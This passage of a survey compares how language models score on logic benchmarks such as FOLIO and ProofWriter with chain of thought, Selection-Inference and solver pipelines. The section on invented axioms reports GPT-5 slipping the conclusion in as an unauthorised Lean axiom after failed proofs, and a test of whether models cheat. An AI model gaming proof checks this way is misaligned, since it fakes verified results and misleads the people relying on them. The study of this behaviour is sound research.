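| Chain of thought with self-consistency | 69.5% | 157 |
| Tree of thought | 70.0% | 158 |

With self-consistency, the model reasons through the same question several times, and the most frequent answer becomes the final one. This removes errors that occur in only some runs, but not those the model makes every time. Tree of thought is a search over partial reasoning. The model proposes several next steps, judges which look promising, and continues from those. If a line of reasoning fails, the search returns to an earlier point.

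The scores of the three methods with written reasoning differ by only two questions, so nearly all of the gain comes from writing out the reasoning, not from the choice of method.

*To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024) collected 1,218 comparisons of chain of thought with direct answering from 110 papers. The average gain on logical reasoning was 6.9 points, so a gain of five points was ordinary at the time. The average was 12.3 points on mathematics, 14.2 on other tasks that involve manipulating symbols, and less than one on everything else. Single results can be far from these averages. For example, GPT-4 rose from 77.4% to 98.8% on PrOntoQA.

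With chain of thought, GPT-4 still got about 70 FOLIO questions wrong. Han and colleagues examined these errors and found that in about 65% of them, the model failed to build an accurate chain of reasoning for a complex problem. Another 25% contained a faulty derivation within a step. So GPT-4 had more trouble building a chain of reasoning than drawing single inferences.

### Selection-Inference

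Creswell and colleagues, who ran the Gopher evaluation at DeepMind, had already designed a method around this difference in 2022. Their method, Selection-Inference, is a loop that uses the language model for two separate jobs:

1. **Selection.** The model gets the story and the question, and picks out a few sentences that are enough for one inference.
2. **Inference.** The model gets only those sentences, without the question, and writes one new fact that follows from them.
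3. The program adds the new fact to the story and goes back to step 1.

After a fixed number of rounds, the program stops and takes the last new fact as the answer.

One of the problems in their prompts has four premises: Fiona is red, red people are nice, nice people are kind, and people who are both kind and red are white. The question is whether Fiona is not white. Each round takes one inference step. In the first round, the right selection is "red people are nice" and "Fiona is red", which gives "Fiona is nice". The second round uses this fact to derive that Fiona is kind, and the third that she is white.

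When Creswell and colleagues let the model write its selections freely, it often made up facts. They therefore had the program calculate the probability the model assigned to each sentence of the story as the next piece of text, and select the most probable one. The model's input for each inference also leaves out the question, so the model can't choose an answer first and justify it afterwards.

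They tested the method on ten tasks. Five were from ProofWriter, and five were from bAbI, a set of very simple stories about people, places and animals. These are the scores under the strict generative method, which requires an exact match:

| Method | 7 billion parameters | 280 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answering | 2.94% | 31.19% |
| Chain of thought | 41.32% | 44.03% |
| Selection-Inference | 58.75% | – |

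Selection-Inference raised the small model's score from 2.94% to 58.75%, beating a model 40 times its size even when the larger model used chain of thought. But this rise greatly overstates the improvement in reasoning. The small model's direct answers scored 57.31% with multiple-choice scoring, and they failed here mostly because of their form.

The comparison with chain of thought has a similar problem. On the ProofWriter tasks alone, the small model scored 57.93% with Selection-Inference and 15.73% with chain of thought. The large model scored 21.12% with chain of thought. Selection-Inference was only eight points above the 50% expected from guessing, and chain of thought was so far below 50% that many answers must have been in the wrong form. If the overall averages give all ten tasks equal weight, chain of thought did better than Selection-Inference on the bAbI tasks, with about 67%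 against 60%.

The better evidence for splitting up the work comes from fine-tuning. Creswell and colleagues trained one copy of the small model to select sentences and another to draw inferences from them, both on single steps from ProofWriter. The inference model was over 99% accurate after 300 rounds of training. After 40,000 rounds, the selection model was still noticeably worse on problems that needed more steps. Choosing the first sentences for a long proof requires some idea of the later steps. Together, the two trained models answered 78.95% of ProofWriter questions correctly.

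### QMFOLBench: the same model with reasoning on and off

Developers train today's reasoning models to reason at length, so these models don't need an outside program to keep them reasoning. Users can turn the reasoning off in some of them, which allows a cleaner comparison of scores with and without it. Zheng and colleagues made this comparison on QMFOLBench, their set of 2,880 generated problems.

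Each problem starts as a chain of 5, 10, 15 or 20 rules, and this number is the problem's depth. The generator then adds 5, 10, 15 or 20 extra conditions and alternatives at random places in the chain, and this number is its width. A tiny invented example with a depth of 2 and a width of 2 would be:

- Every fried dish is crispy or salty.
- Every dish that is crispy and hot is popular.

Together, these rules entail that every dish that is fried and hot is popular or salty. The generator also adds a fact, such as "No dish is salty." This makes "Every dish that is fried and hot is popular" True and "Some dish is fried and hot but not popular" False. For an Unknown item, the generator doesn't settle whether the statement is true. For example, if every dish in the story is fried and hot but some could be salty, the dishes may or may not be popular.

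Some problems also contain up to 20 distractors, which are rules that share a property with the real ones but never change the answer. The labels are perfectly balanced, so chance level is 33.3%. These are the results for leading models of early 2026 and some smaller ones, in percent:

| Model | Reasoning | All items | True items | False items | Unknown items | No distractors | 20 distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
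| Gemini 3.1 Pro | High | 99.03 | 100.0 | 99.3 | 97.8 | 99.65 | 98.78 |
| GPT-5.4 | High | 97.40 | 99.4 | 93.9 | 99.0 | 98.09 | 96.35 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | On | 92.19 | 98.1 | 86.4 | 92.1 | 97.22 | 87.85 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | On | 90.87 | 99.1 | 90.3 | 83.2 | 92.36 | 89.76 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | High | 80.03 | 98.0 | 67.5 | 74.6 | 85.94 | 76.56 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Off | 76.22 | 83.5 | 68.5 | 76.6 | 87.67 | 66.15 |
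| Qwen3-32B | On | 63.47 | 70.9 | 52.3 | 67.2 | 76.74 | 50.35 |
| GPT-5.4 | Off | 60.31 | 77.1 | 11.9 | 92.0 | 68.06 | 54.69 |

Reasoning raised GPT-5.4's score by 37 points and DeepSeek-V3.2's by 15. About three quarters of GPT-5.4's gain came from the False items. With reasoning off, it got 11.9% of these right, much worse than guessing, and answered Unknown to 87.7% of them.

The length of the proofs can't explain this, because the generator builds True and False items from the same kind of rules and facts, and the False conclusion is the negation of the True one. In the example, both answers depend on deriving that every hot fried dish is popular. GPT-5.4 managed such derivations for 77.1% of the True items. Zheng and colleagues suggest that models tend to reason forwards from the premises and, if they don't reach the conclusion, answer Unknown without trying to prove its negation.

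With reasoning off, GPT-5.4 answered Unknown to two thirds of all the questions, so its 92.0% on Unknown items is less impressive than it looks.

Reasoning also made the models much less sensitive to distractors. Adding twenty distractors lowered DeepSeek-V3.2's score by about 22 points with reasoning off, but by less than three with reasoning on. To check whether the extra length caused the drop, Zheng and colleagues added 600 tokens of irrelevant filler to the problems without distractors. They tested this on Qwen3-32B, the model most affected by distractors, and its score fell by only one point.

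The one answer that Zheng and colleagues print from DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning off still contains a numbered explanation before the label. For that model at least, the comparison is between a short chain of thought and a long one. The gap in scores might be larger if the long one were compared with a one-word answer.

A reasoning mode does not guarantee a good score. Qwen3-32B scored lower with reasoning than DeepSeek-V3.2 did without it, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high effort scored only four points higher than DeepSeek-V3.2 without reasoning. Qwen3.5-27B is newer and slightly smaller than Qwen3-32B and scored 29 points higher. It used about 15,000 tokens per problem, while GPT-5.4 at high effort used about 2,700.

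Scores also varied with subject matter. With reasoning on, DeepSeek-V3.2 got 96.67% on stories about universities but 77.92% on stories about mathematics with the same logical structures. In one mathematics story, a premise is that every natural number is a multiple of 2, and the conclusion is that no natural number is a Mersenne number (a number of the form 2ⁿ − 1). The model answered True, using the fact that Mersenne numbers are odd. The label is Unknown because that fact isn't in the premises.

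### Why written steps can help

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network made of a stack of layers. To produce one token, the model runs the text through the stack once. Each layer can build only on the results of the layers below it, so the number of layers limits how many steps the model can carry out when each step needs the result of the previous one.

This limit no longer applies when a model writes out its reasoning, because each intermediate conclusion becomes part of the text and is available from the first layer when the model computes the next token. Qwen2.5-32B has 64 layers, so its computation is at most 64 layers deep if it answers at once. After a thousand tokens of reasoning, the computation can be about 64,000 layers deep.

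There are mathematical results about how much this adds. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, survey them for transformers with a fixed number of layers and realistic limits on numerical precision:

- Without written steps, such a transformer can only solve problems in a class called TC⁰. These are the problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve, however long the input gets.
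- If the number of written steps grows only with the logarithm of the input length, the transformer still can't get beyond TC⁰.
- If the number of steps can grow as fast as some fixed power of the input length, transformers with a slightly idealized form of attention can solve exactly the problems in P, the class that ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time. Merrill and Sabharwal proved this in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023).

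Most experts believe that P is larger than TC⁰, though nobody has proved it.

In logic tests, a model must work out what follows from a list of facts and "if … then" rules, which is one of the hardest problems in P. If P is larger than TC⁰, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve all such problems without writing intermediate steps. When each rule has only one condition, the problem is easier and amounts to checking whether a chain of rules leads from one property to another, such as from "shiny" to "dull". *Let Me Think!* (2025) gives theoretical evidence that transformers can't do even this in general without written steps.

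But these theorems are about problems that grow without limit, so they don't explain why a particular model fails on a five-step problem. With the right weights, BERT's 12 layers are enough for ten steps of SimpleLogic. Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, calculated that a related theorem would guarantee failure for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model only if the prompt had about 10^(10^34) tokens, far more than there are atoms in the universe.

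In practice, a model is limited by what it has learned to do in a single run, which can be much less than its layers would allow. Kurtulush tested three open models with and without written reasoning. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the smaller Qwen model's accuracy rose from 23.1% without written reasoning to 91.1% with it. Accuracy without written reasoning fell as problems required more successive steps, while accuracy with it stayed about level. GPT-4's direct answers on ProofWriter also got worse as proof depth increased.

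By the same account, reasoning should add little to tasks that need few successive steps, and researchers mostly find this. Kurtulush's models gained at most 4.6 points on two sets of multiple-choice knowledge questions. *SyntaxBench* (2026) tests operations on the individual characters of a text. On four of its easy tasks, reasoning made no difference to Gemma4-31B's scores, and Qwen3.6-27B did better without it in one setting. *Do LLMs Really Struggle at NL-FOL Translation?* (2025) reports the same average accuracy with reasoning on and off for two Qwen3 models translating English sentences into logical formulas.

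The result on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, fits the pattern less well. Chain of thought raised the larger Qwen model's score by 23 points but lowered the smaller one's by 29.

### Do solved examples still help?

In the 2022 FOLIO tests, each model's prompt included eight solved examples. Such examples often make little difference to newer models' scores and can lower them.

*Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2025) found that some of the benefit of examples came from faulty scoring. A common scoring program for GSM8K took the last number in a model's text as its answer, although the prompt asked for the answer in a box. Models given no examples therefore lost marks for correct answers, and examples helped mainly by showing models how to present the final answer. With the scoring corrected, recent models usually did best with no examples. Replacing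 half of the words in the examples with "XXX" hardly affected Qwen2.5-72B. Older and weaker models, such as LLaMA2-7B, still improved with examples under the corrected scoring, so the eight FOLIO examples may have taught the models of 2022 more than a format.

Worked examples can make reasoning models less accurate. In *From Harm to Help*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) gave five such models one to three problems similar to the test problem, with solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model. On the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, one example lowered accuracy by roughly 6 to 16 points, and three lowered it by up to 35. These figures are rough because the AIME has only 30 problems a year, but all five models also got worse on a larger set of science questions. The models tended to treat the new problem as if it were the example and copy steps that didn't apply.

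More examples can reverse this. Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, gave models up to 128 worked examples. On geometry problems, the reasoning model Qwen3-14B rose from 66.18% with 16 examples to 73.07% with 128, and its reasoning became about a quarter shorter. Llama 3.3, which is not a reasoning model, sometimes got worse with more examples. Chung and colleagues also found that the examples most similar to the test question worked worse than the least similar ones. This may explain part of the disagreement, because Wang and colleagues picked similar examples.

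No single number of examples is best for all models. In *When 1+1 ≠ 2* (2026), which tests calculations with dates and times, GPT-5-nano scored 76.6% with two examples and 67.8% with eight.

None of these four studies used first-order logic problems. A few examples could still help convey FOLIO's conventions, though a clear instruction might work just as well without giving the model examples to copy.

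### Does a low score show that the ability is missing?

A language model's score measures its performance under one prompt, one scoring method and one limit on answer length, which is different from its competence. The linguist Noam Chomsky drew a similar distinction in 1965 between speakers' competence, what they know about their language, and their performance, what they do with it on a given occasion. For example, someone who loses track of a long sentence in a noisy room still knows the grammar.

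Concluding from a low score that a model can't reason assumes that the test would have revealed the ability if the model had it. This assumption has often been wrong. GPT-5.4 recognized only 12% of False conclusions with reasoning off, but 94% at high effort. DeepMind's small model scored 3% or 57% on the same tasks, depending on how the researchers scored it.

A fairly measured near-chance score from direct answering is still evidence that a model can't solve the problems without writing anything down. It is much weaker evidence about what the model can do with written steps. Similarly, a person may be able to multiply two six-digit numbers on paper but not in their head.

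A near-chance score is stronger evidence that a model lacks an ability when other methods have also failed. Most of the GPT-3 versions that Saparov and He tested stayed at chance on PrOntoQA even when they wrote out their reasoning. Two methods failed there, so it is more likely that those models lacked the ability. The FOLIO paper has no such second test for GPT-3's 42.7% on HybLogic, because it reports chain-of-thought scores only for GPT-4.

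The main objection to this defence of the models is that an ability that appears only under special prompting is fragile. People who use a model don't know which prompt will bring the ability out, and they can't check every answer against an official label. Researchers who try many prompts and report the best one will also report some scores that are high by luck. Some of the improvement may also be due to the prompt rather than the model. In Selection-Inference, the researchers decided to split each step in two, stopped the model from making up facts, and set the number of rounds.

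The objection has some merit, but it applies more to some methods than others. An instruction to think step by step contains no information about the problem, so any improvement has to come from the model. Selection-Inference provides a general procedure, but the model must still choose the relevant facts, which was the harder part of the work. A prompt that explained how to solve the particular problem would show little about the model's own reasoning ability.

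The objection is weaker still for current reasoning models, because they reason at length without any special prompt. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2 also handled distractors better with reasoning on, which would be unexpected if the ability were fragile. DeepSeek's 19-point gap between stories about universities and stories about mathematics is a better example of fragility, since the logic was the same in both.

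## Is the difficulty in reading the sentences or in drawing the inferences?

The source of the difficulty depends on the kind of problem. The models of 2022 and 2023 made most of their errors in inference on long problems in simple English. On FOLIO's freely written stories, they did worse at translating the sentences into exact logic than at answering the question directly.

Experiments separate the two difficulties by having a language model translate the English sentences into logical formulas, a step called formalization, and having a solver do all the inference. The solver makes no logical mistakes, so a wrong answer almost always means a bad formula or a faulty test item. If the model scores higher with the solver than alone, it was losing points on inference.

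### One sentence on its way to the solver

One of FOLIO's shortest stories has the premises "All squares have four sides" and "All four-sided things are shapes". The conclusion is that all squares are shapes. A correct translation is:

- ∀x (Square(x) → FourSided(x))
- ∀x (FourSided(x) → Shape(x))
- Conclusion: ∀x (Square(x) → Shape(x))

To test the conclusion, the solver assumes that it is false, which means that some object c is a square but not a shape. The first premise implies that c is four-sided, and the second then implies that c is a shape. This contradicts the assumption, so the solver returns True.

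When Olausson and colleagues gave this story to GPT-3.5, it wrote FourSides(x) in the first formula and FourSided(x) in the second. A person would hardly notice the difference, but a solver treats them as two unrelated predicates. This means c can have FourSides without having FourSided, and no contradiction follows. The solver can't prove the opposite conclusion either, so it returns Uncertain, and the model gets a very easy question wrong.

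GPT-4 translated this story correctly but made similar mistakes elsewhere. It turned "Heinrich Schmidt was a Nazi German politician" into a single predicate, NaziGermanPolitician, so the solver could not derive that Schmidt was German. Translations like these lose information but rarely add false information, so the solver typically returns Uncertain where the label is True or False.

### Giving the model the formulas

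A simpler experiment needs no solver. Han and colleagues, who made FOLIO, replaced the English in their prompts with the official formulas and had the models answer directly, as before. In 2022 they also tried giving both together:

| Model | English only | Formulas only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (text-davinci-002) | 51.10% | 50.93% | 50.57% |
| Codex | 56.04% | 57.00% | 57.97% |
| GPT-4 (2024) | 64.16% | 64.01% | – |

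The largest change is about four questions out of 227. If misreading the English had caused many of the models' errors, using the formulas should have raised their scores substantially.

This argument has two weak points. Formulas may be harder for a language model to read than English, which could cancel out any gain from their exactness. Han and colleagues also suggest that Codex did slightly better with formulas because its training data contained more of them.

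The other weak point is that some official formulas are wrong, so a model that reasons perfectly from them gets the wrong label. Olausson and colleagues found faulty annotations for 22 of the 204 validation items. For eight of these, the official formulas lead to a different label from the official one. For ten, the number of formulas doesn't match the number of premises, and for four, the parentheses don't balance. (Brunello and colleagues later audited the formulas more thoroughly.)

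A story about aeroplanes shows how easily a sentence can be mistranslated into logic. One of its premises is that the plane T10 is either both a Boeing 737 and in Delta's fleet, or neither. The official formula is Boeing737(t10) ⊕ Delta(t10), which means that exactly one of the two is true, the opposite of the English. The mistake does no harm here because the printed conclusions are all about a different plane.

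If the test set has about as many errors as the validation set, those errors could hide a gain of a few points from the formulas, but could hardly hide a gain of twenty points.

### Giving the inference to a solver

Han and colleagues also had the models write the formulas themselves and passed these to a solver. The results differ sharply between the two halves of FOLIO:

| Model | WikiLogic, direct | WikiLogic, with solver | HybLogic, direct | HybLogic, with solver |
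|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (text-davinci-002) | 61.88% | 41.61% | 42.70% | 52.00% |
| Codex | 64.29% | 50.71% | 48.35% | 58.96% |
| GPT-4 (2024) | 75.43% | 59.12% | 53.10% | 67.93% |

The solver raised every model's score on HybLogic, the half that annotators wrote from logical templates, and lowered it on WikiLogic, the freely written half. With it, GPT-4 answered about 17 more questions correctly on HybLogic and about 17 fewer on WikiLogic. Its overall score would therefore be about 64% with or without the solver, and that score alone would suggest that the solver made no difference.

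The most likely explanation is that HybLogic and WikiLogic are difficult in different ways. HybLogic problems need long chains of reasoning, which a solver handles easily, and their sentences follow fewer patterns. Han and colleagues counted 33 different logical sentence structures in HybLogic and 53 in WikiLogic. WikiLogic conclusions usually need fewer premises, so a solver helps less, and the more varied sentences make the model more likely to write an incorrect formula.

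GPT-3 scored 42.70% on HybLogic, which is near chance. With the solver it got about 11 more questions right, so the low score was partly a failure of inference. But 52% is still low, and nearly all of the remaining errors must come from the formulas, so GPT-3 also had trouble reading the sentences.

The losses on WikiLogic don't show that the models misunderstood the sentences, since GPT-4 must have understood most of them to answer 75% of the questions directly. To write formulas, a model also has to use the same name for the same property throughout the story, decide whether each "or" allows both options, and spell out things that every reader takes for granted. Models learn to translate from examples that use FOLIO's official formulas, and Olausson and colleagues found no consistent pattern in how those formulas treat "either … or".

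The scores with a solver also slightly overstate how accurately the models translate. A failed translation often leads to the answer Unknown, which is correct for 27% of the test conclusions. GPT-4 may therefore have translated fewer than 67.93% of the HybLogic problems correctly.

### LINC and Logic-LM

Two systems from 2023 developed this approach further. In LINC, by Olausson and colleagues, the language model translates each problem ten times. The solver Prover9 works out a label from each translation, and the most frequent label becomes the answer. Repeating the translation helps because errors in many of the translations stop the solver. This happened in 38% of StarCoder+'s translations, 24% of GPT-3.5's and 13% of GPT-4's. The most common cause was using one symbol in two roles, for instance "Summer" both as a property of a year and as the name of something that students love.

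| Model | FOLIO, best result without a solver | FOLIO, LINC | ProofWriter, LINC |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder+ | 41.8% | 56.0% | about 82% |
| GPT-3.5 | 54.9% | 62.6% | 96.4% |
| GPT-4 | 75.3% | 72.5% | 98.3% |

LINC's gains are much larger on ProofWriter than on FOLIO. With chain of thought, GPT-4 scored about 72% on ProofWriter and GPT-3.5 about 44%. At reasoning depths of 2 or more, GPT-3.5 did no better than chance even with chain of thought. With LINC, it was nearly perfect at every depth, so it must have translated ProofWriter's long lists of simple sentences almost without error. Its near-chance scores on the deeper problems therefore came from errors in inference.

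Without a solver, StarCoder+ scored at chance even at depth 0. Its score of about 82% with LINC shows that it read most of the individual sentences correctly but struggled to combine them or to pick out the relevant ones. A solver can also reach the correct answer despite a dozen irrelevant premises.

Olausson and colleagues ran a control experiment to test whether writing formulas helps by itself. The model wrote the same kind of formulas but chose the label without a solver. This did not improve on direct answering on either FOLIO or ProofWriter, so LINC's advantage comes from the solver.

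### The two methods fail on different questions

GPT-4 scored nearly the same on FOLIO with LINC as with chain of thought, but the two methods often missed different questions. Of the 182 questions, chain of thought missed 45 and LINC missed 50, and only 21 of these were the same. Counting a question as correct when either method got it right would give a score of 88%. Olausson and colleagues examined the 21 questions that both methods missed and found that 16 were ambiguous or faulty, which leaves only five sound ones. One faulty question, for example, had a premise that was only a fragment, "Either Zaha Hadid's design style or Kelly Wearstler's design style."

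The two methods also make different errors. Because it was missing information, LINC answered Uncertain 57% of the time, although that label was correct for only 36% of the questions. It correctly identified only 60% of the True and False conclusions, compared with 75% for chain of thought. But when LINC did answer True or False, it was right 93% of the time, compared with 81% for chain of thought, where GPT-4's own reasoning led it to choose those labels too readily.

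One FOLIO question shows what GPT-4 found hard about inference. The premises, reworded, are:

- Nothing that can carry several passengers is empty.
- Every airline can carry several passengers.
- Every plane is empty.
- Every Boeing 707 is a plane.
- Unless Greyhound is an airline, no Greyhound planes exist.

The conclusion is that a Greyhound is a Boeing 707, and the label is False. If it were one, it would be a plane, so it would be empty, couldn't carry several passengers, and therefore wouldn't be an airline. By the last premise, no Greyhound planes would exist, which contradicts the supposition. A solver always starts by supposing the conclusion and looking for a contradiction, but none of GPT-4's ten attempts with chain of thought did. In two of the attempts that Olausson and colleagues print, GPT-4 looked for a premise linking Greyhound to Boeing 707s, found none, and answered Uncertain.

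According to Canoğlu and Qara, Logic-LM, by Pan and colleagues, differs from LINC mainly in that it chooses among several solvers and has the language model revise its formulas when a solver returns an error. Han and colleagues (2024) list FOLIO scores of 78.1% for Logic-LM, 73.1% for LINC and 68.9% for GPT-4 with chain of thought.

In 2026, Canoğlu and Qara ran both systems again with five newer models, most of them small, fast versions such as GPT-5 Nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. These are the averages:

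| Method | FOLIO | ProofWriter | ProverQA (hard) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answering | 80.0% | 83.2% | 65.4% |
| Chain of thought | 80.9% | 87.0% | 65.0% |
| Logic-LM | 83.1% | 81.6% | 73.9% |
| LINC | 78.0% | 96.4% | 64.8% |

Three years later, LINC still helped a great deal on ProofWriter and not at all on FOLIO. Direct answering has become much better on both, so a solver can add less. Logic-LM did better than LINC on FOLIO but was the weakest of the four methods on ProofWriter, so how the system is built matters as well as the general idea of using a solver.

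### When one model writes both the formulas and the proof

In LINC the language model writes the formulas but doesn't have to prove anything. Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026), in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, had GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 write both the formulas and a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. GPT-4 had earlier produced working proofs in only 10–15% of cases when it had to do both at once.

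On 203 FOLIO problems, GPT-5 reached 85.3% and DeepSeek-R1 reached 86.6%. These scores leave out the few answers whose Lean code still contained errors after three attempts. If those count as wrong, GPT-5 scores about 84% and DeepSeek-R1 about 82%.

Kim and colleagues then split the work into two stages. The model first wrote only the formulas, then received them with the English and had to write a proof without changing the formulas. Accuracy fell to 69.9% for GPT-5 and 76.4% for DeepSeek-R1, or about 57% and 65% if failed code counts as wrong.

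This happened because the model had to settle every formula in the first stage, before it knew what the proof would need, and could not revise any of them in the second. The models had not become worse at reading or at logic. The formulas also varied more between runs. One run translated "Someone either advertises cleverly or offers discounts" as a statement about at least one person, and another as a statement about everyone. GPT-5 gave the same answer in all three runs on 94% of the problems when it did both stages at once, but on only 72% when the stages were separate. Formalization and inference are hard to separate completely because a good translation depends partly on what one wants to prove with it.

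#### Invented axioms and mistranslated premises

In Lean, the premises of a story become axioms, which a proof may use without justification. In 73 of its 609 two-stage runs on FOLIO, GPT-5 added an axiom in the second stage, against the prompt's instructions. Kim and colleagues examined 105 such additions, from FOLIO and a second dataset, and in 59 of them the new axiom was the conclusion GPT-5 was supposed to prove. This tended to happen after a genuine attempt at a proof had failed.

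DeepSeek-R1 almost never added axioms. When it went wrong, it had usually mistranslated a premise in the first stage, which is harder to detect than an added axiom because the proof still matches the formulas.

A question about the Olympics shows both behaviours. One premise is that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the conclusion is that it won the most medals at the last summer Olympics. The proof also needs an unstated premise, that winning the most medals in the host city means winning the most medals at those games. GPT-5 translated the stated premise correctly, as a statement about a place, and could not complete the proof. It then added the conclusion as an axiom, but described this step as illegitimate and answered Uncertain. DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise as if it were already about the Olympics, which made it identical to the conclusion, although its reasoning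 included the remark that this reading "would make the theorem trivial". It answered True, which is the official label, so the less faithful translation was marked correct.

Kim and colleagues had expected that models might cheat this way more generally, since Lean checks the proof but not whether the axioms match the English. They tested this by telling the models which answer to prove, running each problem once with True as the target and once with False. When the target was wrong, the models mostly reported failure. On FOLIO, the models proved both answers for only 7 to 11 problems, depending on the model and the prompt, and most of these had contradictory premises. In one story, James works in the lab according to one premise and doesn't according to the next. Without the faulty problems, zero to four cases remained.

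The researchers also had another model, Claude Opus 4.5, judge the translations behind 124 wrong answers from the runs in which one model did everything at once. It rated 77% of them faithful. A valid proof from faithful formulas can't lead to a wrong label, so these cases suggest that the test items were faulty or ambiguous, or that the judge missed errors. It missed subtle errors in 6 of the 50 cases the researchers checked by hand.

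### Checking the translation

*FOL-Proof* (Clark and Katz, 2026) describes a program that checks a language model's translations into logic more reliably than another language model would. The program uses a hand-written grammar of English to list the possible readings of a sentence and turns each into a formula. "Every student read a book", for example, can mean that each student read some book or that there is one book that they all read. A solver then tests whether the language model's formula is equivalent to any of these formulas, and if it is, the program certifies the translation.

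Clark and Katz had three small open models translate datasets of template English into formulas for a solver. Between 66% and 74% of the translations matched the official formulas, so the models made many errors even on very simple sentences. About 15% of the solver's answers on ProofWriter were wrong when it used the first translation that would run. Every answer was right on ProofWriter, RuleTaker and PrOntoQA when it used only certified translations.

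One would expect this if all the remaining errors are in the translation. But a single uncertified sentence blocks a whole problem, and the system answered only 25.5% of the ProofWriter questions, 70.2% of the RuleTaker questions and 56.7% of the PrOntoQA questions. Clark and Katz did not test it on FOLIO, whose sentences would be much harder for such a grammar.

### Using a prover only when the model is unsure

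Canoğlu and Qara also developed a method of their own. It combines a model's reasoning with a prover, here again Prover9, and does not depend on one translation of the whole problem:

1. The language model writes its reasoning as a list of steps, each of which names the premises or earlier steps that it uses. It also gives a label.
2. The system translates each step separately, and Prover9 tests whether it follows from what it cites. The system discards the steps that fail.
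3. If the model's label is True or False, it stands. If it is Uncertain, Prover9 tries to prove the conclusion, and then its negation, from the premises and the surviving steps. If one of these proofs succeeds, the label changes to True or False.

On the same 182 FOLIO questions that Olausson and colleagues used, the five models averaged 82.4% before the prover was used and 88.4% afterwards. The second figure is 5.3 points higher than Logic-LM's, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.3 to 8.5 points. On the hard part of ProverQA, the average rose from 65.0% to 78.8%. Most of this improvement remained when the prover was given only the premises, so the surviving steps help less than the second attempt does.

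The prover changed only 63 of the 910 FOLIO answers, and 57 of the new labels were correct. So few changes could help so much because the models' mistakes on True and False conclusions were mostly answers of Uncertain. Across FOLIO, ProofWriter and ProverQA, the models answered Uncertain for 27% of the True conclusions and 31% of the False ones, but called only 0.2% of the True conclusions False and 2.7% of the False ones True. Canoğlu and Qara also let the prover overrule True and False answers. It changed at most 15 out of 2,500, and did slightly more harm than good.

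The models' individual steps were mostly sound, with 93% passing the prover's check. On ProverQA, the chains that wrongly ended in Uncertain were also mostly valid, but they were only about half as long as the successful ones because the models stopped too early. GPT-4's chain-of-thought errors on FOLIO followed a similar pattern.

Translation still limits how much the prover can help. The prover settled 77% of the ProofWriter questions that the models had wrongly left open, but only about half of those from FOLIO, where the sentences are harder to formalize. It also changed 52 labels wrongly across the datasets, 41 of them because the formulas contradicted each other, which allows a prover to derive anything.

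## How do current models score, and why has FOLIO levelled off near 85%?

The leading models of 2026 get about 85% of FOLIO's questions right, roughly the same as those of 2025. Wrong labels in the dataset could account for about half of the missing 15 points. Ambiguous sentences may account for some of the rest, and the models still make mistakes.

### Scores in 2026

The most recent comparison comes from Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *HyperLogic*, a paper about a new Chinese logic test. They ran three models at maximum reasoning effort on 200 questions from each of seven older benchmarks. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, from July 2026, and two Chinese models from August, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Missing or unreadable answers counted as wrong.

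| Benchmark | Content | GPT-5.6 Sol | GLM-5.3 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthQuest | Puzzles about liars and truth-tellers | 100.0% | 99.5% | 100.0% |
| ZebraLogic | Logic grid puzzles | 100.0% | 99.5% | 98.5% |
| SATBench | Puzzles made from logical formulas | 97.5% | 97.0% | 98.0% |
| FOLIO | Stories written by people | 85.0% | 86.0% | 84.5% |
| LogicBench | Stories built around inference rules | 87.0% | 81.0% | 77.5% |
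| Multi-LogiEval | Stories that need one to five steps | 81.0% | 79.5% | 69.0% |
| DivLogicEval | Everyday statements in unusual combinations | 80.5% | 77.5% | 79.5% |

On FOLIO, the three models answered 170, 172 and 169 of 200 questions correctly. The standard error of each score is about 2.5 percentage points, so these results don't show that any of the three is better than the others.

GPT-4's best FOLIO score in 2024 was 70%. Kim and colleagues later measured 85.3% for GPT-5 and 86.6% for DeepSeek-R1, which came out in January 2025. Both models had to write proofs in Lean. DeepSeek V4 Pro came out more than a year and a half after DeepSeek-R1 and scores about the same on FOLIO. On 100 questions from Multi-LogiEval, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 70% to 72%.

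Some small, fast models have also reached 85%. These are the chain-of-thought scores behind the averages that Canoğlu and Qara report:

| Model | FOLIO | ProofWriter | PrOntoQA | ProverQA (hard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 85.2% | 85.3% | 100% | 63.8% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 83.5% | 93.8% | 100% | 71.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 82.4% | 87.1% | 99.5% | 71.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 76.9% | 72.9% | 98.0% | 59.0% |
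| GPT-5 Nano | 76.4% | 96.0% | 100% | 59.0% |

ChatGPT scored 47.4% on PrOntoQA in 2023, slightly below chance. Four of these five models now answer all 200 PrOntoQA questions correctly, even when prompted for only the label. The fifth, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scores 76.0% that way. On ProofWriter, where ChatGPT scored 35.5%, label-only scores range from 53.3% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to 96.4% for GPT-5 Nano.

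The best models' low score on FOLIO could come from misread sentences or from wrong labels, because FOLIO's more natural writing is harder for models to read and for people to label correctly. The three benchmarks near 100% in the first table are also far from easy, but their English is simple and a program computes their answers. The length of FOLIO's arguments can't explain the low score, because most conclusions need between one and eight premises, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 99% on QMFOLBench, where the chains have up to 20 rules.

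### The audit of FOLIO's validation set

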